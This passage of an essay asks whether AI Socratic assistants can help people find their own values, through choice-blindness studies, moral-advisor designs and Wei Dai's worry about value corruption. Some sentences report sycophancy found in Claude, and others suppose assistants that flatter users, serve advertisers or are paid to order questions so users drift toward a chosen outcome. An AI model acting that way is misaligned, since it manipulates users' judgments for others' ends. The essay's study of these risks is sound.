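The premise also assumes that people are bad at noticing what has influenced them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested something close to this with a magic trick. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some participants saw general principles and others saw current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to explain their answers, a slip of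 paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing different wording underneath. Two of the statements they now read aloud meant the opposite of the ones they had rated, so someone who had opposed the monitoring appeared to have supported it.

Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers judged that 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Indifference does not explain this very well, because the accepted reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points, and participants missed 31% of reversals even when their original answer was at the end of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions did no better than others.

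People can keep political views that were falsely presented to them as their own. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a tablet to move some of the answers 140 participants gave to the other side of the scale. A week later, participants still took the side opposite their original answer on 41% of the issues where they had accepted the false answer, compared with 12% where the researchers had changed nothing. The shift was larger among those who had to give reasons for the false answer than among those who only confirmed it.

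Researchers call this choice blindness, but some people may notice the switch and say nothing out of politeness. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 64 people chose between pictures and were sometimes then shown the one they had rejected. With colour photographs, they pointed out 56% of the switches at the time, and afterwards correctly identified 83% of those they had not reported. Their pupils also widened at switched pictures, whether or not they said anything. Many thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the switches were part of the experiment. With faces, which are harder to tell apart, they later identified only 29% of the switches they had not reported.

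Social setting also affects the results. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed unreliable. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of false answers in one experiment and 41% in another with a different design. In an Argentine version by Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, voting intentions did not change, and participants were less confident about the altered answers even when they had not detected the alteration.

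These results make it unsafe to read the 69% as the share of people who do not know their own moral views, but they do not explain all of the findings. Hall and colleagues ended by asking increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd, and few participants who had accepted a reversal said they had noticed it. Politeness also does not easily explain a changed answer on a new questionnaire a week later.

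In *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019) suggest that the person who defends the reversed answer may have changed her view rather than being mistaken about it. She would then be wrong only in assuming that she had held it all along. They find this at least as plausible as the usual interpretation in some cases, particularly moral and political ones. Under either interpretation, something she did not notice has affected the position she defends, and her reasons sound like her own. This is good evidence that such influence is possible, and that being able to give reasons for a value does not show where it came from.

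It is weaker evidence about values, because the participants gave opinions on difficult public questions in a single sitting. A trick with a clipboard probably could not convince the graduate that she had never cared about prestige. Strandberg and colleagues cite research in which people's party affiliation stayed the same for almost four decades. Hall and colleagues resist concluding that their participants had no real attitudes, and suggest some flexibility is sensible on issues as complicated as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

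The experiments also don't show that more reflection would help. Giving reasons made people hold on to the false answers. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett also discuss a 1993 study by Wilson and Kraft, in which people who listed reasons for how their relationship was going changed their attitude to it. The new attitude did not predict what they later did. An AI that asks the graduate why she wants the job, or summarises her answer slightly wrongly and invites her to elaborate, could have the same effect.

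### What people already have

Upbringing gives people many of their values, but also the means to question them. Without some unexamined influences, a person would have nothing to reflect with. The graduate, for example, had to be taught what vanity is and what is wrong with it before she could ask whether her ambition was vain. The sociologist Melvin Kohn argued that parents whose jobs let them use their own judgment come to value self-direction and pass this on to their children. *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work* quotes his conclusion that each of these links is strong. Kohn's correlations may partly reflect genes, but they are a reminder that families can pass on the habit of thinking for oneself.

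Influences also conflict. A teenager may hear at home that money matters, at church that it doesn't, and from her friends that she can care about it as long as she hides it. She can't follow all of them, so she has to make up her mind. *One way or another…or both* describes adolescence as a time when young people encounter more kinds of difference while their moral reasoning improves. Some people have less of this protection from any single influence than others, and the graduate has little because the people around her agree about her career.

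People have long had ways of examining their values together. Some Christians follow Ignatius of Loyola in reviewing each day for what drew them towards or away from God. Quakers facing a hard decision can ask for a clearness committee, a small group that asks them open questions and doesn't give advice. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor helps clients state their own reasons for changing instead of supplying reasons for them. All of these are close to what a Socratic AI assistant is supposed to do, but they involve people who can notice a long silence or remember what someone was like as a teenager.

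A short conversation with a stranger can also change minds. In a 2016 experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, door-to-door canvassers spent about ten minutes encouraging people to take the perspective of transgender people. Attitudes toward transgender people improved, and the effect was still there three months later. So even without AI, people can change attitudes they have absorbed. But the canvassers wanted a particular result, so this was persuasion as well as reflection, and it does not show that anyone's values became more authentic.

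The premise about unaided values is therefore true in a modest form. People often fail to notice how their surroundings shape their values, and they can defend a view without knowing how they came to hold it. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that parents, advertisers and friends have determined most of a person's values and that nobody has ever helped her understand them.

### AI compared with what?

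AI-assisted reflection will look best when compared with drifting alone into a decision, as when the graduate takes the job because the start date arrives. Almost any pause for thought, including a long walk, might improve on that. If she does better after talking to an AI than after doing nothing, the reason may be the hour she set aside. To show that the AI made the difference, a study needs a comparison group that spends the same hour writing answers to a printed list of good questions.

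Good human conversation is a more demanding standard. A fair comparison would match a trained listener who asks open questions with a well-designed Socratic assistant, and give both a similar brief and a similar amount of time. If the assistant were compared with a tired friend, or a skilled counsellor with an ordinary chatbot, the result would mostly reflect the mismatch. Both people and AI can also bias the conversation. An aunt who left the profession may have a grudge or a regret, and an AI may have a cultural skew from its training or, in some products, be designed to serve advertisers.

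The fair comparison depends on the claim. Showing that AI helps people reflect better than other people can requires comparing it with a trained listener. If the claim is only that AI can give people more authentic values than they would otherwise reach, the comparison is with whatever they would otherwise have done. For many people, that may be talking to a worried parent, reading a forum or doing nothing, rather than meeting with a clearness committee. Researchers could estimate what people would otherwise do by offering an assistant to a random half of a group of graduates and recording whom everyone in the group talked to over the following months. Comparing the two halves would also show whether the assistant added to graduates' conversations with other people or replaced some of them.

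## How a Socratic assistant is meant to work

Any such trial would need an assistant, and designs for one go back to the 1990s. They differ mainly in how much of the thinking they leave to the user. Several would prompt hardly any reflection, which matters for the premise that an AI can prompt the right kind.

### Machines, nudges and advisors

The designs that leave the least to the user have a machine make the moral decisions. The computer scientist James Gips suggested in 1995 that machines might override or correct human choices, since they would be impartial, consistent and tireless in working out what is right. Lara and Deckers also discuss the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who argued that humanity should let ethical robots replace it entirely. If a machine like Gips's decided which job the graduate takes, she would have nothing to reflect on.

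Other designs rely on nudges, which are features of a setting that steer people towards one option without forbidding the others, such as a cafeteria display that makes the apples easier to see than the cakes. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) discusses a proposal by Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin for companion robots that would encourage and discourage their owners much as people do with one another. They imagined, for example, robots that fostered attitudes in line with John Rawls's principles of justice. The graduate's robot might droop whenever she mentioned her firm's ranking. She could ignore it, but any effect it had would come from making her uncomfortable, not from giving her a reason.

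Lara objects that such nudges bypass deliberation, and that AI would make them harder to resist because it could learn from a user's past behaviour which cues work on her. He doesn't object to nudges that make people more reflective. Michał Klincewicz, for example, has proposed robots that use practical Stoic advice to stop people brooding over the past or over things they can't control. On Lara's view, a design must therefore engage the user's reasoning as well as leave her free to refuse.

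Moral advisors start from the user's own values. In Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen's 2015 version, the user picks values from a list and ranks them, and the software recommends whatever fits the ranking best. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017), Giubilini and Savulescu point out that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack information. Someone who cares about the environment, for example, may not know which bin her paper cup belongs in. Their advisor would gather the facts and apply her values to them impartially and consistently. A Catholic who didn't know what the Church's teaching implied in some situation could use a version that Catholic experts had programmed. For people who can't state their values, the software would ask how they judge various situations and derive rules from the answers. Experts would also add basic filters to keep the advisor from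 ever recommending killing or stealing.

Lara objects that such an advisor needs no reflection from its users. Once they have entered their values, they only have to accept or reject its advice. They don't have to understand how the advice follows from their values, so without the software they would decide no better than before. They also have little reason to reconsider those values, especially if they think the software is reliable. Savulescu and Maslen conceded that their system might encourage deference more than deeper reflection.

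Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that surprising advice can make people think. If a user chooses utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone, the advisor may tell her to give away most of her income. She might then give more, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, adds that part of understanding a value is seeing what it requires in practice. If the graduate ranked prestige first and the advisor told her to miss her brother's wedding for a client dinner, she would probably learn something about her ranking.

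But this only works when the advice feels wrong to her. If the advisor told her to accept the firm's offer, it would agree with her parents, her classmates and the recruiters, and she would have no reason to look further. An advisor can expose a value whose consequences the user dislikes, but it will tend not to expose the values that everyone around her shares, which are the ones she is least likely to have examined already.

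### What SocrAI would ask

Lara and Deckers wanted software that starts without a list of values and questions whatever the user proposes. Ethics teachers already had simple programs like this. One presented the case of Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. From time to time the program asked whether the doctors should do as Cowart wished, then offered material that might change the student's mind. Lara's version, which he calls SocrAI, would hold an open conversation about any moral question.

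The user speaks first and proposes an answer. SocrAI then tests it in several ways:

- **Factual support.** If the answer depends on a factual claim that the evidence contradicts, the assistant points this out and asks the user to revise.
- **Conceptual clarity.** It asks what the user means by words that have several meanings.
- **Logic.** It looks for fallacies and contradictions. If she defends one judgment by appealing to everyone's happiness and another by appealing to respect for persons whatever the consequences, it asks for a further principle that reconciles them.
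- **Ethical theories.** It tells her what the main theories imply about the issue and warns her if her view departs a long way from common sense or the law, though it doesn't treat either as correct.
- **Imagined perspectives.** It helps her work out how other people involved think and feel, possibly by using virtual reality to put her in their position. Lara added this in 2021. He asks only for understanding, not compassion, because requiring compassion would build in a moral view.

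Lara and Deckers suggest that the assistant challenge the user with questions as simple as "Is this your last reason?" and "What do you mean with this word?" After each challenge, she could defend her answer or change it, and the assistant would then test any new answer. It would also warn her if she was too tired or hungry to decide well, and advise her on how to carry out her decision.

Suppose the graduate says that she should take the job because a prestigious career matters to her. The assistant first tests conceptual clarity by asking what she means by "prestigious". She says she means respected. "Respected by whom?" it asks, and she realises that she is thinking of about thirty people from her course. She adds that the firm does the most interesting work. The assistant then tests factual support by asking how she knows, and she admits that the recruiters told her.

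It then tests her logic by asking, "You said earlier that you like to form your own views. Does that fit with choosing a firm by its ranking?" She thinks it does, because highly ranked firms train people well, and the assistant accepts this as a reason. It then draws on ethical theories, explaining that some philosophers would ask which job does the most good and others would ask what sort of person each job would make her. The second question bothers her more. The assistant also asks her to imagine how her choice would look to a tenant facing eviction who might have been her client at the legal aid clinic. She says the tenant would understand her wanting to pay off her debts first.

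By now she has revised her answer. She wants the training, cares less about the prestige than she thought, and plans to stay for two years. The assistant's last question is about carrying out this plan. It asks, "How would you know, after two years, that it was time to leave?" It also mentions that it is one in the morning and suggests she look at her answer again tomorrow.

Some of this reflection fits the tests of authenticity that philosophers have proposed. The factual questions bring the graduate closer to what a better-informed version of her would want, and the logical ones make her values more coherent. But Lara and Deckers designed the criteria to improve moral judgment, and none of the criteria directly concerns where a value came from. The graduate mentioned the recruiters only because the assistant was checking a fact. An assistant meant to make values more authentic would need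 to ask how she came to want prestige and whether she minds having come to want it that way. It might also apply Frankfurt's test by asking whether she wants to be moved by this ambition.

One objection to SocrAI is that it would merely make people better at arguing for whatever they already think, as the Greek sophists supposedly did for their pupils. Lara replies that many widely held moral positions could not survive demands for consistency, precision and evidence. That may be true of positions about how to treat other people, but a fondness for prestige is harder to refute because it needn't rest on any false belief. A clever graduate could answer every question and end up better at defending an ambition she would disown if she thought about where it came from.

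People also have to want to use it. In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates often leaves the people he questions confused and annoyed. Lara prefers the Socrates of the *Theaetetus*, who compares himself to a midwife helping others give birth to their own ideas. Lara hopes that users will tolerate being challenged by something that has no doctrine to teach, though it is disputable whether SocrAI's criteria are that neutral. He accepts that the assistant will mostly appeal to people who already want to examine their lives. Berber expects many of them to lack the persistence it requires, and others to become more indecisive.

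### Compared with a human teacher

Lara also considers why anyone would need software for this, since a human teacher with philosophical training could use the same method and consult the same databases. He compares how well the two would teach, stay neutral and motivate people, and concludes that SocrAI would be better overall if its designers took certain precautions.

SocrAI could search far more information than a human teacher and would be available at any hour and in many languages. It could also monitor whether the user had slept. Lara thought a human would be better at conversation, because the software of 2021 was slow and missed nuances, and he worried that SocrAI would at first be too expensive for most people. Both problems have largely gone, because today's language models converse fluently and anyone with a phone can use one for free.

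His other arguments for the machine now look weaker. Lara thought it could be more neutral than a person because it would lack the biased emotions that humans evolved, provided nobody manipulated it. But language models learn human biases from human writing, and Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, cite evidence that the models can amplify these biases in moral judgments. Lara also expected a machine to be more predictable than a human teacher, but Kim and Ahn note that a model may give different judgments, with different reasons, when given the same dilemma twice.

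Lara's motivational argument has two parts. He expects people to act on conclusions they have worked out for themselves, which would be equally true with a good human teacher. He also argues that they would take a machine's observations more seriously than a person's, because they believe machines lack many human limitations. However, Kim and Ahn cite research in which people trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones. The Wharton participants who preferred ChatGPT's advice didn't know it came from a machine. People who distrust a machine's advice might still answer its questions, but Lara offers no experiment on this.

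The remaining case for the assistant is based on access. The graduate can talk to it at one in the morning and drop the subject without offending anyone. Lara also thinks that shy or irritable people might do better with a machine. This is a good reason to think that AI could reach people no teacher would reach, but not that it would question them better than a teacher would.

Lara proposes several precautions for SocrAI. It should try to improve only the user's thinking, not work on her emotions. It should have no human or animal form, because people become attached to robots that have one. It should not imitate the user's moods or personality to win her trust, since this could make her dependent or easier for a malicious designer to manipulate. She should also be able to pause the conversation at any time and ask where its information comes from and why she should believe it. Two years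 earlier, Lara and Deckers had suggested giving the assistant a personality like the user's so that she would trust it more. Lara's later view seems safer for a tool meant to help people find their own values, because a user who feels the assistant is like her may adopt its suggestions without examining them.

### Inspiration and authority

A Socratic assistant must do more than ask questions. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that moral advisors should inspire people instead of telling them what to do. In their example, someone who wants a friend to know that it is raining can tell her or point at the window. She learns the same thing either way, but if she looks out of the window, her belief depends on what she sees instead of on trusting her friend.

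Landes and colleagues think people can rely on authority for many facts, such as who the last Byzantine emperor was. They think morality is different, partly because someone who accepts on another's word that an act is wrong may not understand why. If she doesn't, she can't apply the lesson to a new case or explain herself to the people affected. She also gets no practice in judging, and leaves others to do a task that everyone in a community should share. Authenticity raises a similar problem. If the graduate gave up her ambition because a chatbot told her it wasn't really hers, she would lose her reason for the change as soon as she stopped trusting the chatbot.

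A question can carry authority too. "Are you sure you want to join that firm?" is advice phrased as a question, while "You have mentioned your classmates six times" is a statement the user can check and interpret for herself. She needs to treat the output as something to think about, which makes the assistant hard to design. She will ignore its questions if it seems incompetent, but if it seems too wise, she will give the answer she thinks is expected. Landes and colleagues conclude that a Socratic assistant avoids the second danger because it works through dialogue, but their own point that questions can carry authority suggests that dialogue does not guarantee this.

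Their account does remove the worry that a machine can't help someone it doesn't understand. The researcher might hear the joke, check her figures and find a real mistake, even though her colleague had no idea it was there. In the same way, a question can help the graduate even if the AI understands nothing about her life, because she is the one who has to understand it.

### Which self should the assistant follow?

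An assistant that knew the graduate well could ask more pointed questions. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) proposes a language model called iSAGE, which developers would adapt to one person by training it further on texts by or about her. She could consult this "digital ethical twin" about moral decisions, and it would change as her values did. The training material would need careful selection, because the graduate's recent writing might consist largely of job applications that exaggerate her interest in commercial law.

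Personalisation raises what Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the Anchoring Problem. Lang imagines an assistant that models both who its user is now and who she wants to become, and gives advice meant to bring her closer to the person she wants to be. But people change their minds about who they want to become. The assistant can hold on to the values she started with, which Lang calls dropping anchor, or follow whatever she currently says she aspires to, which he calls chasing the horizon.

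Suppose the graduate started using such an assistant at eighteen, when she wanted to defend tenants against eviction. Now she tells it that she wants to work for a famous firm. Lang distinguishes three possible explanations when a user rejects the assistant's picture of her. The picture may always have been wrong, for instance if she said she wanted to defend tenants only to please a teacher. Her values may really have changed. Or she may still hold the old value and be denying it because living up to it has become too hard. An assistant that keeps to its original picture of her will mistake a real change for a lapse, and one that always updates the picture to match what she says will help her excuse abandoning a value she still holds.

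Lang proposes that the user and the assistant reason about it together. The assistant asks what she used to believe, what she felt when it reminded her of the tenants, and how this case differs from earlier ones in which she did something difficult because she thought it mattered. She has to prove only that she has changed, not that her new value is good. An abrupt, major change with no obvious cause needs more explanation than a small one. The assistant must also give reasons for its doubts, and if the matter remains unclear, it should leave its models as they are until it learns more. By default it favours the values she endorses after deliberation, but it makes exceptions because a feeling that conflicts with them may be the start of a better value. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong.

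This is more sensible than either extreme, but it relies on evidence that earlier findings make doubtful. Lang would count feeling that one has betrayed oneself as a sign of a lapse, and feeling distant from the old value as a sign of real change. But these feelings depend partly on which values a person approves of. The choice blindness experiments showed that reasons are not a reliable guide either. Three years of recruiters' dinners would give the graduate plenty of reasons, and her change was gradual, so she would easily meet Lang's burden of proof. The assistant's advantage is its record. It could show her what she wrote at eighteen and ask what happened, which few people could do as accurately.

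### Reflection scaffolding and today's chatbots

Forethought calls its design for an AI coach "reflection scaffolding". The coach would draw on the user's journals, voice notes and calendar, and optionally on video of how she reacts to a topic. It would use these to build a psychological map of her, which would stay encrypted on her device. She and the coach would agree at the start on what kind of help she wanted. If she seemed to be in a mental health crisis, it would refer her to an expert.

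The most useful addition is having the coach and the user devise experiments and check on them later. SocrAI can ask the graduate what she expects life at the clinic to be like, but she has never worked there. A coach could suggest that she volunteer for a fortnight, then ask what she looked forward to each morning. This would give her evidence that conversation alone could not. Forethought sees few technical obstacles to a moderately useful coach, and suggests training it on how professional coaches handle each step. Developers could start with a single common decision, such as whether to take a job in another city.

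Forethought also suggests that such a tool might improve on an ordinary chatbot by having a more suitable interface and better access to information about the user's circumstances. Its developers could also judge it by what users think after careful reflection rather than by their immediate reactions. Forethought allows that dedicated tools may be no better, in which case it would make more sense to persuade chatbot companies to improve their own products.

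Those companies already endorse some Socratic aims. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to encourage independent thinking, to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users and to act as a firm sounding board for their ideas. But both companies also want their models to be helpful on the user's terms. If the graduate asks which job to take, an ordinary chatbot will usually set out the pros and cons and may well recommend a job, whereas SocrAI would ask what she thinks and why. Models also do not always behave as their developers intend. Anthropic, for example, found sycophancy in Claude.

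Ordinary chatbots also lack a fixed procedure. Lang compares them to freelance writers with few lasting commitments, whose answers vary a great deal with the wording of the request. The graduate can therefore tell a chatbot to ask one question at a time, challenge weak answers and give no recommendation. That single sentence gets her much of what SocrAI offers. But she has to know that she wants to be questioned, and she can cancel the instruction as soon as a question becomes uncomfortable. Landes and colleagues observe that people expect assistants to make choices easier, so a company that made questioning the default might annoy many of its customers.

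In 2025, Berber knew of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement. Kim and Ahn have since built a moral advisor from several language models, which takes a dilemma through 20 steps from a first intuition to a judgment it can justify. Some of the models produce counterarguments and others weigh them. Kim and Ahn ran four versions 500 times each. The versions with several models scored higher for the reasons they gave than the simpler versions, but the system's own models did the scoring and no users took part. Kim and Ahn say that its ability to support human judgment is still a hypothesis.

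## Whether a view changed by an AI's question is still one's own

A Socratic assistant chooses the questions, even though it leaves the conclusion to its user. If the graduate gives up her ambition because of a question she would never have thought of, her new value may be partly the assistant's work. The argument for AI-assisted reflection depends on the assumption that the value is still hers. *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) contains the most developed defence of this assumption.

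### Koralus's argument

Koralus assumes that some of a person's judgments, whether about what is true or about what to do, are her own. He asks which outside influences can change a judgment and still leave it hers. If she looks out of the window and sees rain, her new belief about the weather is clearly still her own. Rhetoric is more suspect, because it changes people's minds for a practical purpose, whether or not this helps them find the truth. Koralus thinks the recommender systems behind social media and online shopping have automated much of this rhetoric.

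He finds a better model in philosophical dialogue. His argument has four steps.

1. Taking up a question can change a person's judgment by her own lights.
2. When this happens, the new judgment is hers no matter who raised the question.
3. An AI can raise such questions.
4. So an AI's question can change her judgment and leave it hers, provided that it helps her towards erotetic equilibrium.

A standard puzzle illustrates the first two steps. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. Her teacher describes someone who looks at his watch at noon, sees that it shows twelve and concludes that it is noon. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but the watch is broken. Most people decide that he did not know the time, and the student will probably give up her definition. Bertrand Russell used a similar example, and Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963.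 It makes no difference whether the student got the puzzle from Gettier or thought of it herself, because her own verdict on the case changed her mind.

"Erotetic" means "relating to questions". A judgment is in erotetic equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering any further question from an appropriate range. Koralus believes that human reason has a built-in aim of reaching this state. A question that helps the graduate reach it serves an aim she already has, so he thinks she owns the result.

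A judgment can be in equilibrium even if nobody has questioned it. The graduate's love for her brother probably is, so Koralus can count it as fully hers without asking her to examine it. He also says that people seek equilibrium only "weakly", meaning that they need to respond to questions that arise but don't have to look for more. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, need not ask whether there are even better friends to eat with elsewhere. Endless questioning would leave people unable to decide anything.

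People can also arrange their surroundings so that their quick decisions match what they would choose after more thought. If someone has stocked her fridge with care, she can decide what to eat by looking inside, and she would choose much the same after thinking about her health or a trip to the shops. If the fridge contains mostly cake and champagne, she would change her quick choice after thinking through questions that she herself considers relevant. The graduate's surroundings resemble the second fridge, because for three years her classmates, the rankings and the recruiters' dinners have all made the famous firm the easy choice.

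Koralus thinks some questions leave a person with a judgment that is not her own. He imagines ordering food through an app in a hurry. He would normally choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same after long reflection. Then the app asks whether he has seen what is most popular in his area today. He worries about missing out and orders that instead. The question removed none of his options, but it led him to a choice he would not stand by on reflection. A sophist, who asks questions to win, can do the same while looking just like a philosopher. Koralus therefore requires the questioner to aim to support the other person's search for equilibrium. He adds that an AI could do this only if it were itself seeking the truth.

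That requirement seems too strong. Suppose a recruiter from a rival firm asks the graduate how late trainees work at the firm she has chosen, solely to poach her. She checks, and realises that she would hate the hours. The recruiter's motive was selfish, but her change of mind is as much her own as the student's was. Koralus himself allows that an observation can raise an issue as well as a question can, and an observation has no aim. A single change of mind should be judged by whether the question helped. The questioner's aim matters because it affects whether later questions will help too.

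A more serious difference between the watch and the graduate's career is that most people agree about the watch but not about how much prestige matters. Koralus accepts that people's basic intuitions differ, so a tutor and a student may both reach equilibrium and still disagree, and he sees nothing wrong with that. But the same person might reach different equilibria depending on what someone asks her.

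### Two answers from one starting point

In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus complains to Socrates that his listeners think they are led slightly astray at each question because they lack practice in question and answer, until the small errors add up to a complete reversal. They feel like weak draughts players with no move left. Adeimantus is describing mistakes, but the order of the questions could decide the outcome even if nobody made a mistake.

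In an invented example, the graduate's concern for status starts at 6 and her concern for time with her family at 5. Each question about one of these values reminds her why she cares about it and adds 2 to its score. Once either value leads by 3, questions about the other no longer raise its score.

| Questions, in order | Status | Family | Effect of further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | Either kind can move her |
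| Status | 8 | 5 | Family questions no longer move her |
| Family, family | 6 | 9 | Status questions no longer move her |
| Family, status | 8 | 7 | Either kind can move her |
| Family, status, family | 8 | 9 | Either kind can move her |

If the AI asks her one question about status, she chooses the firm. If it asks two questions about her family, she chooses a job with shorter hours. She endorses every step in both cases, and both results seem to pass Koralus's test. When the firm leads 8 to 5, more family questions would change nothing and more status questions would only widen the gap. The reverse is true when the other job leads 9 to 6. Her original ranking was not stable, because a single family question would have overturned it. The questions therefore helped her reach an equilibrium, but which of the two she reached depended on what the AI asked.

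The order in which people consider reasons can affect real decisions, even though real values don't come with scores. Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007) studied how people decide when to receive a gift certificate. People tend to be more impatient when they consider delaying a certificate than when they consider getting one early. The researchers traced this difference to the order in which reasons came to mind. It appeared again when participants listed their reasons in the order people naturally used for each decision, and disappeared when they listed them in the reverse order. A further experiment supported the explanation that people's first thoughts interfere with remembering others. The size of the effect may not carry over to choosing a career, which matters much more than the timing of a gift certificate, but the mechanism is close to the one in the invented case.

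Whether both of the graduate's results are authentic depends partly on why the later questions stop changing her view. She may have considered the question about her brother and found that it no longer outweighs everything else. Or she may be tired, or have started defending her position, and no longer be responding to questions at all. Her stability would then be an illusion, because even weakly seeking equilibrium requires a person to respond to questions. The scores would be the same in both cases, and an assistant reading her replies might not be able to tell them apart.

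If the stability is genuine, both results are hers in the sense that she reached them for reasons she accepts. But neither is a value she had all along, and neither is more authentic than the other. The order of the questions settled something her values had left open. The graduate is like someone who knowingly commits to one of several options that are on a par, except that she thinks she has discovered the answer and doesn't realise she is making a choice.

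Unaided reflection depends on order too. She might have dinner with the recruiters before she sees her aunt, or after. That order would be arbitrary, but nobody would have arranged it to get a particular result. If a law firm paid the developer to put the status question first, the firm would have chosen for her between two lives she could endorse. She might well disown her ambition if she learned this, and it would then fail Christman's test.

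It is hard to correct for the order of the questions by reversing it. In the invented case, family questions come too late once she has answered the status question. Alternating between the two values doesn't solve the problem either. If a status question comes first, her score is immediately fixed at 8 to 5. If a family question comes first, the lead changes with every question, so her answer depends on when she stops for the night. The assistant could instead ask equal numbers of questions about both values and have her weigh all her answers together at the end. But status would then always keep its initial one-point lead, and she would return to the ranking that the recruiters had helped to create.

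Reversing the order is more useful as a check. The graduate could go through the questions again a few weeks later, in the opposite order, with an assistant that had no record of the earlier conversation. If she reached the same answer, the order probably didn't decide it. If she reached a different one, she would know the matter was still open and could commit to one of the answers with that in mind. She might remember too much of the first conversation for this to work well. A developer could avoid this by randomising the order across thousands of users and telling them how often it changed the outcome.

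### Values in unfamiliar territory

Koralus relies on a person's own responses to questions to show which of her judgments are stable. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that such responses may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. He drew an analogy with machine learning. A system that recognises pandas in ordinary photographs may label one a gibbon after a change to the image too small for a person to notice (an adversarial example). These systems also tend to do worse when their inputs differ from the ones they learned from (distributional shift). Human values also developed in a limited range of situations, and Dai suspects that they make sense within that range but may give nearly random answers outside it.

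If Dai is right, even an AI that is trying to help could corrupt someone's values. To find out what a person cares about most, it might try many questions and pursue the ones that provoke the strongest reactions, but some of those reactions might not reflect what the person cares about. Dai also thinks that an AI could sincerely produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

Suppose the assistant asks the graduate to look back on her life from ten thousand years in the future, when nobody remembers the firm, the clinic or her brother. She is shaken to find that none of it seems to matter, and each further question strengthens that impression. The assistant has not deceived her, but her reaction may reveal very little about her feelings about her brother, which developed over two decades of ordinary family life.

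Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of AI risks he has tried to make easier to understand, still includes distributional shift as a danger to human values. One of its examples is that AI might give people power over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, and this power might corrupt them.

It is unclear how values could misfire. The image system is wrong because the photograph shows a panda, but if the graduate's reactions simply are her values, they have nothing to be wrong about. Dai has no definite answer, but he notes that some values seem more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain. He thinks random reactions to alien situations are closer to the cosmic ray case. Someone who learned that her new outlook came from a quirk in how she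 responds to one strange thought experiment might well disown it, so his worry makes sense on at least one account of authenticity. He relies mostly on the analogy and offers little evidence, though he suggests that cults may be a case of people exploiting such weaknesses in one another.

Koralus could reply that the question about ten thousand years is outside the appropriate range of questions. Scientists, for example, don't have to rule out being deceived by an evil demon before they trust an experiment. He thinks communities of inquirers work out over time which questions matter, and he calls the resulting set an inquiry complex. But he concedes that no inquiry can fully settle where the range ends. Excluding unfamiliar questions would also exclude too much, since whether women should vote was once an unfamiliar question.

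Some people think reflection itself is dangerous and gut reactions are a safeguard. Goetz (2009) argued for something close to this in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Goetz thinks every culture contains dangerous ideas, along with illogical habits that stop people from acting on them. People who grow up in a religion learn which commandments they can ignore, while new converts sometimes try to follow them all. Reasoning can remove the protective habit and leave the dangerous idea. Goetz suggests that when a conclusion seems repulsive, it may be a sign that this has happened.

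The graduate might say that excelling at work matters more than anything, yet set work aside every Sunday to see her brother. An assistant that tests her consistency would point this out. If she responds by giving up the visits, her values will be more coherent, but she will have lost the habit that kept her bad idea about work from doing much harm.

One answer is that the habits that keep people from acting on their ideas can be worse than the ideas. Goetz notes that Americans long professed that all people are equal while their blind spots kept them from freeing slaves. They needed to follow the idea to its conclusion. A reader of the post objected that converts may be zealous because zealous people are more likely to convert, rather than because converts lack protective habits.

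The psychologist Joshua Greene argues more generally that gut reactions are reliable only where evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared people for the problem, so people should depend more on deliberate reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. His critics reply that following this advice requires knowing which problems people's experience has prepared them for, which is usually in doubt.

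If Dai is right, a strange enough question could mislead both gut reactions and reasoning, but a conflict between them is still a sign that one may be wrong. If the graduate concludes that she should stop seeing her brother and the thought makes her feel sick, she should look for a mistake in the argument before acting on it. She might not find one, and the feeling might be mistaken instead. She gets no warning when both are wrong in the same direction, which can easily happen when she is arguing for something she already wants.

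The best response to Wei Dai's worry may be to wait. Dai thinks a real solution requires a breakthrough in understanding the right way to reflect on values, one so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, he argues that the most important thing for now is to preserve "normative option value", the ability to do the best thing eventually. He is thinking of humanity's future, but the graduate could apply the same idea. She could ask the firm for a later start date, keep seeing her brother, and find out whether her new indifference lasts through a month of ordinary life, where her reactions are more trustworthy than in a conversation about the distant future. But the offer might lapse, and waiting would achieve little if she went back to the same questions every night.

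### Telling a helpful question from a steering one

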